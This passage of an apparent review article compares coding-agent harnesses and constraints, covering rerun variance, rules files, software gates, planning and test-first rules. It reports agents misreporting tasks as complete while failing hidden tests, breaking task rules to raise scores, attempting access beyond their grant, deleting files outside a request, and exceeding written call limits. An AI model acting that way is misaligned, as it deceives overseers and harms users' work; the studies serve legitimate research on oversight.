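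When Liu and Han excluded every task on which either harness had hit a limit or lost an attempt to a technical fault, the gaps shrank to 3.4 and 4.6 points. When they quadrupled the response limit on 73 affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, though the gain could be due to chance (p = 0.076). Giving OpenCode the same instruction to continue that Claude Code uses made no clear difference. The response limit probably explains part of the deficit, but perhaps not all of it.

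This exception partly supports both sides. One model writes very long responses, and a limit that suits most models hurt it badly, which is the kind of harm critics of constraints expect. But Claude Code also had a limit and lost almost nothing to it, because it had a way to recover.

The other exception goes the opposite way. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard set, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points (90% interval: 7 to 23), and it led in both runs. Liu and Han don't identify a cause. The lead is the largest of 21 differences on the hard set, and the largest of many noisy differences tends to overstate the true effect. On the larger set, the same two harnesses were less than 2 points apart.

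### Why identical runs differ

A language model usually chooses each token partly at random. In an agent, one different token can lead to a different command, whose output then influences everything that follows. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the effect by running twelve setups ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The setups combined three models, two harnesses and two temperatures (the temperature setting controls how random the choice of tokens is). The best and worst of ten identical runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the setup.

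Rounding and the way servers group requests cause small differences between runs of the same model, even with the temperature set to zero, which should make the model deterministic. In one task, a model had to add a method to the part of Django that splits long lists into pages. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put the method in the wrong place, which broke the syntax. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

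An agent's average score can be stable even when its results on individual tasks vary a great deal between runs. *SWE-agent* (2024) reported six runs of one harness with GPT-4. Each run solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of tasks, but the agent solved 32.7% of them in at least one run. Stronger models may be more consistent. In Liu and Han's hard set, three runs of Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code disagreed on only 4.4% of outcomes, compared with the median of 13%.

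The number of runs that a fair comparison needs depends on the size of the difference. Let *s* be the standard deviation between identical runs and *d* the true difference between two harnesses. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each harness needs about

16 × (*s* / *d*)² runs.

In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, *s* was typically 1.5 points. Detecting a difference of 2 points therefore takes 9 runs of each harness, which is 4,500 attempts per harness on a set of 500 tasks. Detecting a difference of 1 point takes 36 runs of each, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. A difference of 10 points may show up in a single run of each. A gain as large as LangChain's 13.7 points is unlikely to be noise alone, but a gain of 2 or 3 points from single runs is weak evidence.

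Comparing two harnesses on a small set of tasks can miss a real difference between them. Only tasks that one harness solves and the other fails help to tell them apart, and Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks typically included about six of these. If the harness made no difference, one harness would solve all six about 3% of the time, which is just below the 5% threshold for significance. With only five such tasks, one harness would solve all five about 6% of the time, so even that result wouldn't be significant. Liu and Han calculate that 45 tasks would reveal a true difference of 13 points only about half the time.

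### One task, 52 times

A team usually cares more about its own task than about an average over hundreds of tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave late, asked them to improve it, and scored each result on a million flights the agents never saw. The score is the chance that the program rates a late flight as more likely to be late than an on-time one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the original program scored 0.7148.

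The main experiment paired three harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models and ran each pairing 52 times. Excluding runs that broke the task's rules, the average scores of the six pairings differed by at most 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation within a single pairing (0.0107). When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared harnesses on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Reliably telling the harnesses apart would have taken roughly 39 runs of each with GLM-5.3 and 113 with GLM-5.3 Flash.

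Some of the results support the idea that better models benefit more from a small harness. Replacing GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3 raised the score by 0.0152 in pi, 0.0067 in Hermes and 0.0055 in OpenCode. Pi also gained the most from a switch to DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. This is some of the most direct evidence available, but it is tentative. The researchers noticed the pattern only after seeing the data, and both comparisons start from the same runs, in which pi happened to do worst. When they tested the same programs on flights from a later year, pi's larger gain from GLM-5.3 was no longer distinguishable from the others'. Pi also differs from the other harnesses in more than its number of constraints.

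Agents that broke the rules produced the seven highest scores in the experiment. Written instructions told the agents to train only on the training data and to make each prediction without using other flights in the same batch. Ten of the 312 runs broke one of these rules. The best score was 0.8293 with those ten runs included and 0.7695 without them. None of the agents had seen the hidden flights. Five of the runs had broken the rules by training on extra data from the same year as those flights, so their programs may really have predicted better.

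Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also calculated what a team would gain by making three attempts, rejecting any that broke the rules and keeping the best of the rest. The median score rose by 0.0081, from 0.7412 to 0.7493, a gain larger than the widest gap between two harnesses on any one model. Without the rejections, the median would have been almost the same, at 0.7499. The rejections matter because, at the observed rate, about one in eleven sets of three attempts would contain a run that broke the rules, and a team choosing by score alone would often pick it.

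Three attempts cost about three times as much as one, and checking them takes extra work. The researchers used software to search the code for the two known kinds of violation and read every match, but they could have missed other kinds. The benefit was also smaller on the later year's flights, where the best of three beat a single attempt by only 0.0022. Still, the method leaves the agent free while it works and applies the constraint to the result.

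### Thirty-five releases of one harness

If the extra software in a harness helps a model, later releases of the same harness should score higher. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues tested this in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), using 35 releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source harness. They kept the model fixed and ran every release twice on the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for 3,500 attempts in all.

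The pass rate averaged 30.5% and did not rise significantly. One of the earliest releases had the highest rate, 39%. Tokens per task rose by over 70%, from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. The newer releases sent slightly longer instructions and took 18% more turns.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the changes in pass rate between releases to changes in the harness, not to chance. They are probably right about some of them. Two runs of the same release disagreed on 12.3% of tasks, close to the figure Liu and Han found for reruns. By a rough calculation, that much noise would spread the pass rates of 35 equally good releases over about 10 percentage points. The actual range was 16 points, from 23% to 39%. Releases with more new features also tended to have higher pass rates, although they used more tokens. So some changes may have helped and others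 hurt, with little overall progress.

The study is weak evidence about constraints in particular. Much of the new code, such as support for more languages and a new output format, had nothing to do with them. The model was also far from the frontier, and each attempt was limited to ten minutes, which could penalize a release that does more checking. However, a smaller test with a stronger model gave a similar result. On Liu and Han's hard set, Claude Opus 5 solved 34 tasks with a year-old release of Claude Code and 35 or 36 with a current one.

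### What the product comparisons leave out

Proponents of tight constraints can reply that these studies compare product harnesses, whereas Hashimoto, Lopopolo and Böckeler mostly make claims about project harnesses. None of the experiments measured the effect of adding a team's own linter, architectural rule or approval step to that team's code. Pass rates also don't measure whether a harness makes human developers' experience explicit or directs people's attention to where it matters most, which is how Böckeler describes its purpose.

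SWE-bench tasks also can't show several of the benefits that proponents expect from constraints. The hidden tests check whether a fix removes the bug, not whether it duplicates code or ignores the project's structure. Each attempt starts from a fresh copy of the repository, so a bad pattern can't spread from one task to the next. The repositories are also established open-source projects with test suites that an agent can run in any of the three harnesses. Every run therefore included part of a good project harness, which may be one reason the choice of product mattered so little.

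The reply explains why a project harness could still help, but it isn't evidence that one does. A team that wants to find out faces the same statistical limits as the researchers. If it runs 45 of its own past tasks with and without a new check, it could miss a 13-point improvement about half the time.

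## Written rules compared with checks the agent cannot bypass

The third group of engineers counts something as a constraint only if the agent cannot bypass it, so they regard text in a prompt or a rules file as advice. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) recommends using a rules file to explain what the team wants, and enforcing boundaries in software that the model can't override. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) concludes that runs are auditable and end predictably only if software enforces their structure.

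The view is that agents break written rules often enough to matter, and that a team gets better results by enforcing the same rules in software. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

### How often agents obey stated rules

Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, gave twelve models 60 coding tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules. The rules were placed where a working agent finds them, such as the system prompt, a project's rules file and tool descriptions. The models obeyed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules that applied. Some of this was coincidence, because a model may do what a rule asks without having read it. All twelve models did worse than their overall score on rules that go against what models do by default, obeying between 66.1% and 78.6% of them.

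An agent that obeys most individual rules can still break at least one in most tasks. If a model obeys each rule 86% of the time and its lapses are independent, it will obey all of ten rules only 22% of the time. Another benchmark, ANCHOR, sets rules about which files an agent may change, the order of its work, and how it validates and reports the result. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites ANCHOR results in which the best system met 70.1% of the individual constraints but met every constraint in only 19.0% of tasks.

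These rates are approximate. A model gave 86.8% of the Harness-IF verdicts, and Huang and colleagues chose tasks partly by how well the tasks separated the models in a pilot. Newer models may also follow rules more often. But the rates are far enough below 100% that a team can't treat a written rule as a guarantee.

Dhuri cites ContextCov, a tool that turns the rules in an AGENTS.md file into checks that run outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt.

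### Rules files and finished tasks

An agent can obey every rule and still fail to fix the bug. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* whether rules files help agents finish tasks. They built 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had committed such a file. Four agent-model pairings attempted each task with the developers' file, with a model-generated file, and with no file.

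The developers' files raised the pass rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, and the generated files lowered it by 2. Neither change is distinguishable from zero. On 300 SWE-bench tasks, generated files lowered the pass rate by 0.5 points. Every agent attempted each task once per condition, so the study could have missed a real effect of a few points. The effect on cost was clearer. Generated files raised the cost of runs by 20 to 23%, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

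The agents mostly followed the instructions in the files. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the repository, which explains much of the extra cost. The codebase overviews in many files didn't help agents reach the relevant code any sooner. A hook that enforced instructions the agents were already following would probably have changed the pass rate very little, so the content of the files mattered more for this outcome than enforcement did.

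Other studies disagree about the benefits of rules files. Dhuri's literature review includes one study in which they helped agents complete tasks and another in which they reduced run time and token use. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found no measurable effect on correctness and pointed out that the study of run time and token use did not control for how the file reached the agent.

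### One rules file, four agents

Dhuri tested one 278-word rules file, with instructions on matters such as handling money, storing passwords and querying databases. Four agents built features in small web applications of about 60 to 125 lines. Claude Code worked on 20 applications and the other agents on about 12 each. Each agent worked on each of its applications once without a file, once with the rules file, and once with a neutral file of the same length that contained no checkable rule. Hidden tests checked the results, and the table gives the percentage passed.

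| Agent | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5 | 97.2 | 95.0 |
| Codex CLI | 99.0 | 67.7 | 100.0 |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0 | 97.8 | 96.4 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1 | 96.7 | 97.9 |

Three agents' scores barely changed, and the small differences could easily be noise. Claude Code, for example, did worse with the neutral file than with the rules file. Codex CLI lost almost a third of its score with the rules file but nothing with the neutral one, so something in the rules must have caused the drop.

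The cause was a conflict between two lines. One required an idempotency key for any operation that a caller might retry, such as a payment. The key is a code sent with a request so that the server can recognize a repeat and avoid, for example, charging a customer twice. The other line required the agent to implement exactly what each task specified. In six of its twelve applications, Codex CLI required a key on routes where the task had not mentioned one. The hidden tests failed because they never send a key. The other three agents kept to the task.

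Dhuri hadn't planned this clash, and the hidden tests reflect Dhuri's reading of the rules. Codex CLI's reading is defensible, because a third line required agents to choose the strictest interpretation of anything ambiguous. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete although the code passed the tests it had written but failed more than half of the hidden tests.

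Dhuri concludes that the file was advice, which each agent read in its own way. But Codex CLI failed because it applied one line more strictly than the author intended, not because it disobeyed. The result supports a narrower claim, that a team can't predict how a particular agent will read a sentence. An enforced check treats every agent alike, which helps only if the check is right. A software check that demanded a key on the same routes would have caused the same failures in all four agents.

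Dhuri also cites a study by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex CLI followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of their choices, even though the existing code did things differently. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. Written rules can therefore greatly improve or worsen an agent's choices.

The size of Codex CLI's loss is uncertain. Each combination of agent, application and file ran only once, and the 95% interval for the loss is 11 to 53 points. The 11 mistaken reports come from four applications, because the error in the first step carried over to later ones. The applications were so small that one misreading could make half of the tests fail. The experiment also had little chance of showing a benefit, because automatic checkers found no real bugs of the kinds the rules were meant to prevent, even without the file. All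 31 of their alarms were false.

### The software gate

In a second set of tests, three of the agents could take a tempting shortcut by crossing a stated boundary. Dhuri had switched off the agents' built-in permission prompts. In most of these tests, a software gate stood between the agent and the service it was using. The gate checked each request against a fixed list, with no model involved. It blocked forbidden requests and logged its decisions.

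The agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps behind the gate, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. All five attempts came from OpenCode with DeepSeek, and the gate blocked every one. These are too few attempts to show whether the file made them rarer. In one test, though, OpenCode used access it had not been given for the task in all five runs without the file and tried to in only one run with it, which hints that the file had an effect. The gate stopped that one attempt.

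Dhuri planned to compare the rules file with the gate, but an error in the run script put all the runs with the file or no file in these tests behind the gate. Dhuri therefore couldn't measure how often the agents would have succeeded without the gate, or whether the file alone would have stopped them. The gate also worked only because Dhuri could list the forbidden requests in advance, so it offers no protection against a harmful action that nobody thought to list.

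### Guidelines and narrower tools

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*. They gave agents routine jobs, such as completing a function, moving code to another file or running a test, and measured eleven kinds of misbehavior. These included changing code outside the request, creating unrequested files and failing to read files that the job depended on. They then tried two remedies, separately and together. The first was written guidelines based on common mistakes, and the second was five narrower tools, such as one that can change only the body of a single function.

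The table shows results, in percent, for two harnesses running Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average covers all eleven measures, including failure to do the job.

| | smolagents: average | smolagents: job not done | OpenHands: average | OpenHands: job not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 12.8 | 32.1 | 18.2 | 40.1 |
| Guidelines | 13.0 | 44.0 | 17.0 | 46.9 |
| Narrower tools | 10.5 | 52.6 | 15.8 | 38.8 |
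| Both, selected for each job | 6.1 | 23.9 | 12.3 | 24.8 |

In smolagents, the guidelines cut the share of runs in which the agent didn't read the right files from 52% to 39%. But in both harnesses, agents with guidelines created slightly more unrequested files and failed more of their jobs. In OpenHands, they also made more unwanted changes to existing code. Do and colleagues conclude that the agents lack control over their actions rather than knowledge, and that better prompting alone won't solve this.

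The narrower tools lowered average misbehavior in both harnesses, but they made smolagents fail over half of its jobs. Do and colleagues think the agents had too many tools to choose from and sometimes picked the wrong one. In the combined version, a second model therefore read each request and passed on only the relevant guidelines and tools. This version gave by far the best results. With a different model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, it cut average misbehavior by 12% in smolagents and 32% in OpenHands.

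The study shows that what an agent can easily do matters, not only what it has been told. It doesn't show that written guidelines are useless, since the best version included them. Some of the gain may also come from the selection, which Do and colleagues didn't apply to guidelines alone. The narrower tools weren't enforced checks either. In OpenHands, the agent could still bypass them by using the general file editor and the shell, and it sometimes did.

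The figures for unfinished jobs are the least reliable, because the model that judged them agreed with human annotators in only 72% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also much weaker than current models, which may make better use of guidelines.

### Limits in code and limits in prompts

Dhruv and colleagues came closer to testing the same rules in both forms. An author agent translated files of a particle physics program from Fortran to C++ and a reviewer agent checked the translation, for up to five cycles. One version of this loop ran in CodeScribe, a harness that caps the number of model calls, allows only listed commands and protects certain files. The other ran in Claude Code, with an unrestricted shell and the limits written in the prompt.

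No phase of work in CodeScribe exceeded its limit, because the software stops the agent there. In Claude Code, where the limit was a written instruction, the author agent frequently exceeded it, and in one case made 67 model calls when the limit was 30.

The overruns did not lead to more finished work. With Claude Opus 5, three CodeScribe runs translated 12 to 15 files each, at about $1 and three minutes per file. One Claude Code run translated 15 files at $1.18 and about five minutes per file, with help from notes saved during an earlier Claude Code run. Another translated 13 files at $1.88 and about six minutes per file.

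With Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, the order was reversed, with two CodeScribe runs costing $1.94 and $2.09 per file and the only Claude Code run costing $1.12. Each run translated just three files, so the comparison is very rough. A plausible reason for the difference is that CodeScribe's shell rejected or failed many of Sonnet 5's commands, and each rejection used up a model call. Whether a strict limit saves or wastes money can therefore depend on how often the model runs into it.

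It's also unclear how much of the difference in cost came from enforcement, because CodeScribe and Claude Code differ in their tools and in how they manage the prompt and its cache. How the agents divide the work may matter more than enforcement. The paper's main finding is that the loop cost about a third as much per file as a workflow with many agents. When both ran in Claude Code with Opus 5, with limits only in the prompt, the loop translated the same files for about 40% of the cost.

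The project also shows that an enforced check can miss mistakes. In Dhruv and colleagues' work, software accepted a translated file only if it reproduced the original program's numerical results. One Fortran file defines four levels of numerical precision. Some runs translated these into proper C++ types, while others wrote plain integers, and one of those used the wrong numbers. All of the runs passed because the rest of the translated code never used the definitions, so the mistake didn't affect the results.

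### Where text changed behavior

The best evidence for written constraints comes from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder, and recorded actions outside the request, such as deleting a file the user needed. Each of the 76 scenarios had two versions, identical except for a block of text stating what the agent was allowed to do. In Claude Code with GLM-4.6, agents overstepped in 17.1% of scenarios without the statement and in none with it. The rate fell from 21.1% to 3.9% with MiniMax-M2.7, and from 15.8% to 3.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

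A few sentences thus prevented most of the unwanted actions without enforcement. The effect will usually be smaller, because Qu and colleagues picked these scenarios by hand. When they also varied the wording, the files and other features at random, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6. Results for the original scenarios also varied between runs. With MiniMax-M2.7 and no scope statement, a repeat produced a rate of 6.6%, compared with 21.1% the first time.

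The choice of harness also had a large effect. On a larger set of 500 scenarios, agents overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5% of runs in OpenHands, which asks the user before it continues. They overstepped in 5.4 to 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which Qu and colleagues ran in more permissive modes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.1% in OpenHands to 27.7% in Claude Code. OpenHands still completed about as many tasks as the others. The products differ in other ways too, but the result fits the view that controls in the harness are more dependable than the model's own judgment.

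*SNARE* (2026), a later benchmark from the same group, found unauthorized actions in 19.5% of harmless tasks across 20 combinations of agent and model. Its scenarios were designed to bring out such behavior, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower.

Written instructions also helped teams of agents. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose. A single agent usually prioritized catching cases. A team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model, often built a program that missed many more. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower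 for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with two weaker models.

Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer worked on one module, and often nobody tested the whole program on patients or acted on the failures. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system, share it with the team, and put one programmer in charge of safety, with permission to change any file. With every model, these instructions together brought teams back to the level of a single agent. The specification alone helped only modestly and inconsistently, while the safety lead alone worked with three of the five models.

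Both parts of the remedy were text. Srinivasan and colleagues also tried stricter procedures, which helped less. They required a reviewer agent to approve each module before it counted as finished, but this did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. They didn't try an ordinary automated test that rejects the program if it misses too many cases. Such a test might have worked as well as the safety lead, but someone would first have had to decide that catching cases mattered more than cost.

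The successful instructions in these two studies told the agents something that was not in the code, such as the limits of a request or who was responsible for the whole system. The codebase overviews that Gloaguen and colleagues tested mostly repeated what agents could discover for themselves. This difference may explain why some text has a large effect and some has none, although no study has tested this directly.

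### Where the three views part

The disagreement between the three views comes down to four practical questions. The table shows what each view implies.

| Question | Use tight constraints | Leave capable models mostly free | Count only enforced checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do constraints make the code more correct? | Yes, because agents get feedback while they can still fix mistakes | Less and less, because better models make fewer of the mistakes | Only if the agent can't finish without passing the check |
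| Do they reduce the cost of a run? | Yes, if an early correction replaces later rework | Usually not, because instructions and extra steps use tokens | Hard limits prevent overruns, but written limits may not |
| Do they speed up delivery? | Yes, because people review and repair less | Only if they save more time than the added steps take | Yes, if reviewers can skip what software has already checked |
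| Do they make the work easier to audit? | Yes, because plans, tests and approvals leave a record | Not necessarily, because a free agent can also leave a full trace | Yes, if the software keeps a record the agent can't change |

A constraint that rarely blocks an agent can still make the agent's work easier to audit. Dhuri's gate blocked requests in only 5 of 90 steps, so it had little effect on most of the work. But it logged every request that reached it, including those from the 85 steps in which the agent didn't try to cross a boundary. An auditor could use that log without relying on the agent's own account.

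## Which constraints raise correctness, and for which models

Comparisons of whole products can't show which part of a harness helps. In September 2026, two research groups built simple harnesses with parts they could switch on and off, and tested them with models of different strengths. In both studies, whether a part helped depended on the model and the task.

### Five additions to a minimal harness

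Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, added five kinds of component to mini-SWE-agent, first one at a time and then all together in a version they call NanoHarness. They ran each version on all 200 of ProgramBench's program-rebuilding tasks. With mini-SWE-agent alone, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.88 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.14. The score appears to be the average percentage of hidden tests that the rebuilt programs passed. The table shows the change in points.

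| Component | What it does | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | Adds separate tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Task-specific subagents | Lets the agent hand work to helpers that study the original program, compare outputs or review the result | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| General subagents | Offers helpers for standard stages of development, such as architecture design | Loss | Loss |
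| Planning | Keeps a short task list in the prompt | Small gain | Small gain |
| Skills | Lets the agent load how-to guides when it needs them | Small gain | Larger gain |
| Context compression | Shortens long outputs and old history | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All of these | | +7.37 | +6.21 |

Both general and task-specific subagents work under tight constraints. Each starts with an empty history, can use only listed tools, can't delegate further and has to return a structured report. But only the task-specific ones raised the scores, so the restrictions alone can't explain the gain. Making more tool calls can't explain it either, because the general subagents also made many more than the minimal harness did.

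The full NanoHarness beat the version with only task-specific subagents by less than 2 points. It included the two components that had lowered scores on their own. Hu and colleagues didn't test a version without those two, which might have scored higher. They report no repeat runs or margins of error, so the smaller effects in the table could be noise.

The researchers think the successful components helped agents explore more sensibly. On ProgramBench, an agent learns what to build by running the original program with different inputs. Some agents tried far too many inputs and ran out of steps, while others started writing code after only a few. With task-specific subagents, Qwen3.7-Max made both mistakes less often.

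Two programs illustrate the change. When rebuilding jq, a tool for processing JSON data, the agent ran 133 probes and passed 24.7% of the tests in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 43 probes and 68.2% in NanoHarness. When rebuilding calcurse, a calendar program, it ran only 3 probes and passed 61.7% of the tests in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 45 probes and 75.2% in NanoHarness. Hu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the gains aren't typical. They also cut the benchmark's limit from 1,000 steps to 300 to save money, which makes wasted probes more harmful than usual.

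### Planning and typed tools in four models

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 22 versions of one harness for each pairing of model and benchmark, making 176 settings in all. Twenty versions combined five ways of handling a long history with four limits on its length. Of the other two, one switched off planning and one removed the typed tools, leaving the agent with a shell. The table gives the pass rate and mean cost per task.

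| Model | Planning and typed tools | No planning | Shell only, with planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SWE-bench Verified** | | | |
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% ($0.09) | 13.6% ($0.02) | 10.2% ($0.03) |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% ($0.34) | 46.6% ($0.25) | 42.4% ($0.35) |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% ($2.33) | 67.8% ($3.31) | 69.4% ($1.11) |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% ($3.14) | 69.0% ($4.65) | 45.4% ($1.72) |
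| **Terminal-Bench 2.1** | | | |
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.5% ($0.14) | 9.0% ($0.08) | 3.4% ($0.02) |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 28.1% ($0.28) | 28.1% ($0.38) | 23.6% ($0.41) |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 44.9% ($2.43) | 46.1% ($2.52) | 50.6% ($1.70) |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 37.1% ($2.22) | 39.3% ($3.71) | 43.8% ($2.75) |

Planning here means the model keeps a written task list, which the harness shows it at every step. Planning nearly doubled the smallest model's pass rate on SWE-bench Verified. Without a plan, 68.6% of that model's runs ended before it had edited any file, compared with 27.8% with one. The two strongest models rarely stopped early, and planning lowered their pass rates slightly, though the drops could be due to chance. But it cut their costs on SWE-bench Verified by about 30%, mostly because they took fewer steps to recheck a fix they had already made. On Terminal-Bench, the saving was about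 40% for Mistral and only 4% for the largest Nemotron.

Typed tools also helped the smallest of the three Nemotron models most. With only a shell, it kept calling tools that didn't exist, and 66% of its Terminal-Bench runs ended that way. The largest did better with the shell alone and cost about half as much on SWE-bench Verified, because it could combine several operations in one command.

Mistral's results show that a strong model doesn't necessarily work well with only a shell. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored slightly higher than the largest Nemotron when it had all its tools, but its score fell 23 points when it had only a shell, and a third of those runs ended without an edit. On Terminal-Bench, where it already did most of its work through the shell, it scored 7 points higher without the typed tools, although that gain could be due to chance.

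The typed tools came with enforced checks. The harness refused to edit a file the agent hadn't read, and it ran a linter after each edit to a Python file. The largest Nemotron did better with the shell-only version, which had neither check. But Fan and colleagues changed the tools, instructions and checks together, so their results don't show whether the checks themselves helped or hurt.

The two studies seem to disagree about shortening an agent's history. Fan and colleagues found that shortening raised pass rates on SWE-bench Verified by an average of 35.7 points when the model could read only 32,000 tokens at once, but by only 2.7 points at 128,000. Most of the benefit came from preventing crashes when the history no longer fit. Hu and colleagues allowed 350,000 tokens, so they probably had few crashes to prevent, and shortening mainly removed details the agent still needed. Their agents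 also stopped much earlier when the history was shortened. With Qwen3.7-Max, they stopped after 62 steps instead of 104.

### Repairing bugs and building programs

On SWE-bench Verified, planning didn't make the two strongest models more accurate, and typed tools helped only one of them, Mistral, but on ProgramBench, NanoHarness raised the scores of two strong models by 6 to 7 points. Much of the difference between these results probably comes from the tasks. Hu and colleagues also ran ten models, five from the Qwen family and five from DeepSeek, in both mini-SWE-agent and the larger OpenCode. On 300 bug reports and requests from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest.

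The pattern reversed on 70 ProgramBench tasks, where only the newest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better in OpenCode. On GitTaskBench, a set of 54 tasks that agents solve using code from existing repositories, the weaker models in each family again gained nothing from OpenCode.

Hu and colleagues point out that repairing a bug follows a fairly fixed routine and usually changes a few functions. Models may also have trained heavily on this kind of task. Rebuilding a program, by contrast, can take tens of thousands of lines of code, and the agent has to organize the work itself.

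Both patterns would make sense if a harness helps most when a task is hard for the model but within its reach. A weak model may need a plan to get as far as editing a file, while a strong one doesn't. On a whole program, even the strong models failed about half of the tests, so a harness could still help them, but the weak ones may have been unable to use what it added. The DeepSeek results on SWE-bench Pro fit this explanation. DeepSeek-R1 gained little from OpenCode, the models after it gained more, and the strongest gained only 0.6 points, or about two tasks. Anthropic similarly found its evaluator worthwhile only for tasks the model couldn't do reliably alone. Nobody has tested the explanation directly, though, and the samples of harder tasks were small.

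Liu and Han's finding that Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent fixed equally many bugs may also not hold for other tasks. On ProgramBench, Hu and colleagues found that Claude Code outscored mini-SWE-agent by 9.5 points when both used Qwen3.7-Max and by 7.6 points when both used DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

All fourteen models in the two studies come from families known for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google might behave differently. For bug fixing, Hu and colleagues collected older leaderboard results in which OpenHands led mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. They have no such figures for whole programs. If the trend for whole programs continues, the best closed models would gain even more from a good harness. But they may organize a large project well without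 one, and the gain would then shrink as it did for bug fixing. Hu and colleagues also switched off their models' extended reasoning, which might partly substitute for a plan.

### Test-first rules

Neither study tested a rule that a team adds for its own code. One such rule is test-first development, which means writing a test for a feature before writing the code to pass it. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) told a small model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, to work this way on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. It still solved 31 of them, but its changes broke 9.9% of previously passing tests, up from 6.1% without the instruction. When it also had a list of which tests covered which files, it broke 1.8% and solved 29 tasks.

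Alonso and colleagues conclude that small models benefit more from knowing which tests to run than from instructions about procedure. Their evidence depends heavily on five tasks, which account for 406 of the 562 tests broken without instructions and 687 of the 799 broken under the test-first rule. In four of those five, the agent given both the rule and a list of tests to run submitted no change, so it couldn't break anything. On the other 95 tasks, the agents broke 156 tests without instructions, 112 with the test-first rule and 143 with the rule and the list. The test-first rule may therefore have done no harm in most tasks.

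Stronger models don't seem to benefit from being told to write tests either. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the instructions about writing tests for four models on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5.2 normally wrote a new test file in 2.4% of tasks. When asked to write one, it did so in nearly every task but still solved 359. Gemini 3 Pro solved 371 tasks without that request and 366 with it. Two models that usually wrote tests, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, solved 13 and 9 fewer tasks when told not to. None of these differences is statistically significant, but the data can't rule out a loss of several percentage points for the last two models. All four models could still run the tests already in the repository.

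A test that an agent writes for itself contains only what the agent already believes about the task. In Chen and colleagues' data, most models wrote test files with far more lines that printed values than lines that checked them. *TDD-Agent* (2026) reports that in one experiment, writing tests before the code helped only a little if the agent didn't then use the results to revise its work. The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) finds no basis for ranking test-first above test-after in general. Adding tests can help by clarifying the goal, letting the agent choose among several attempts, or showing it what to repair, but we can't tell which of these happened from a difference in scores.

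### Tests that come from outside

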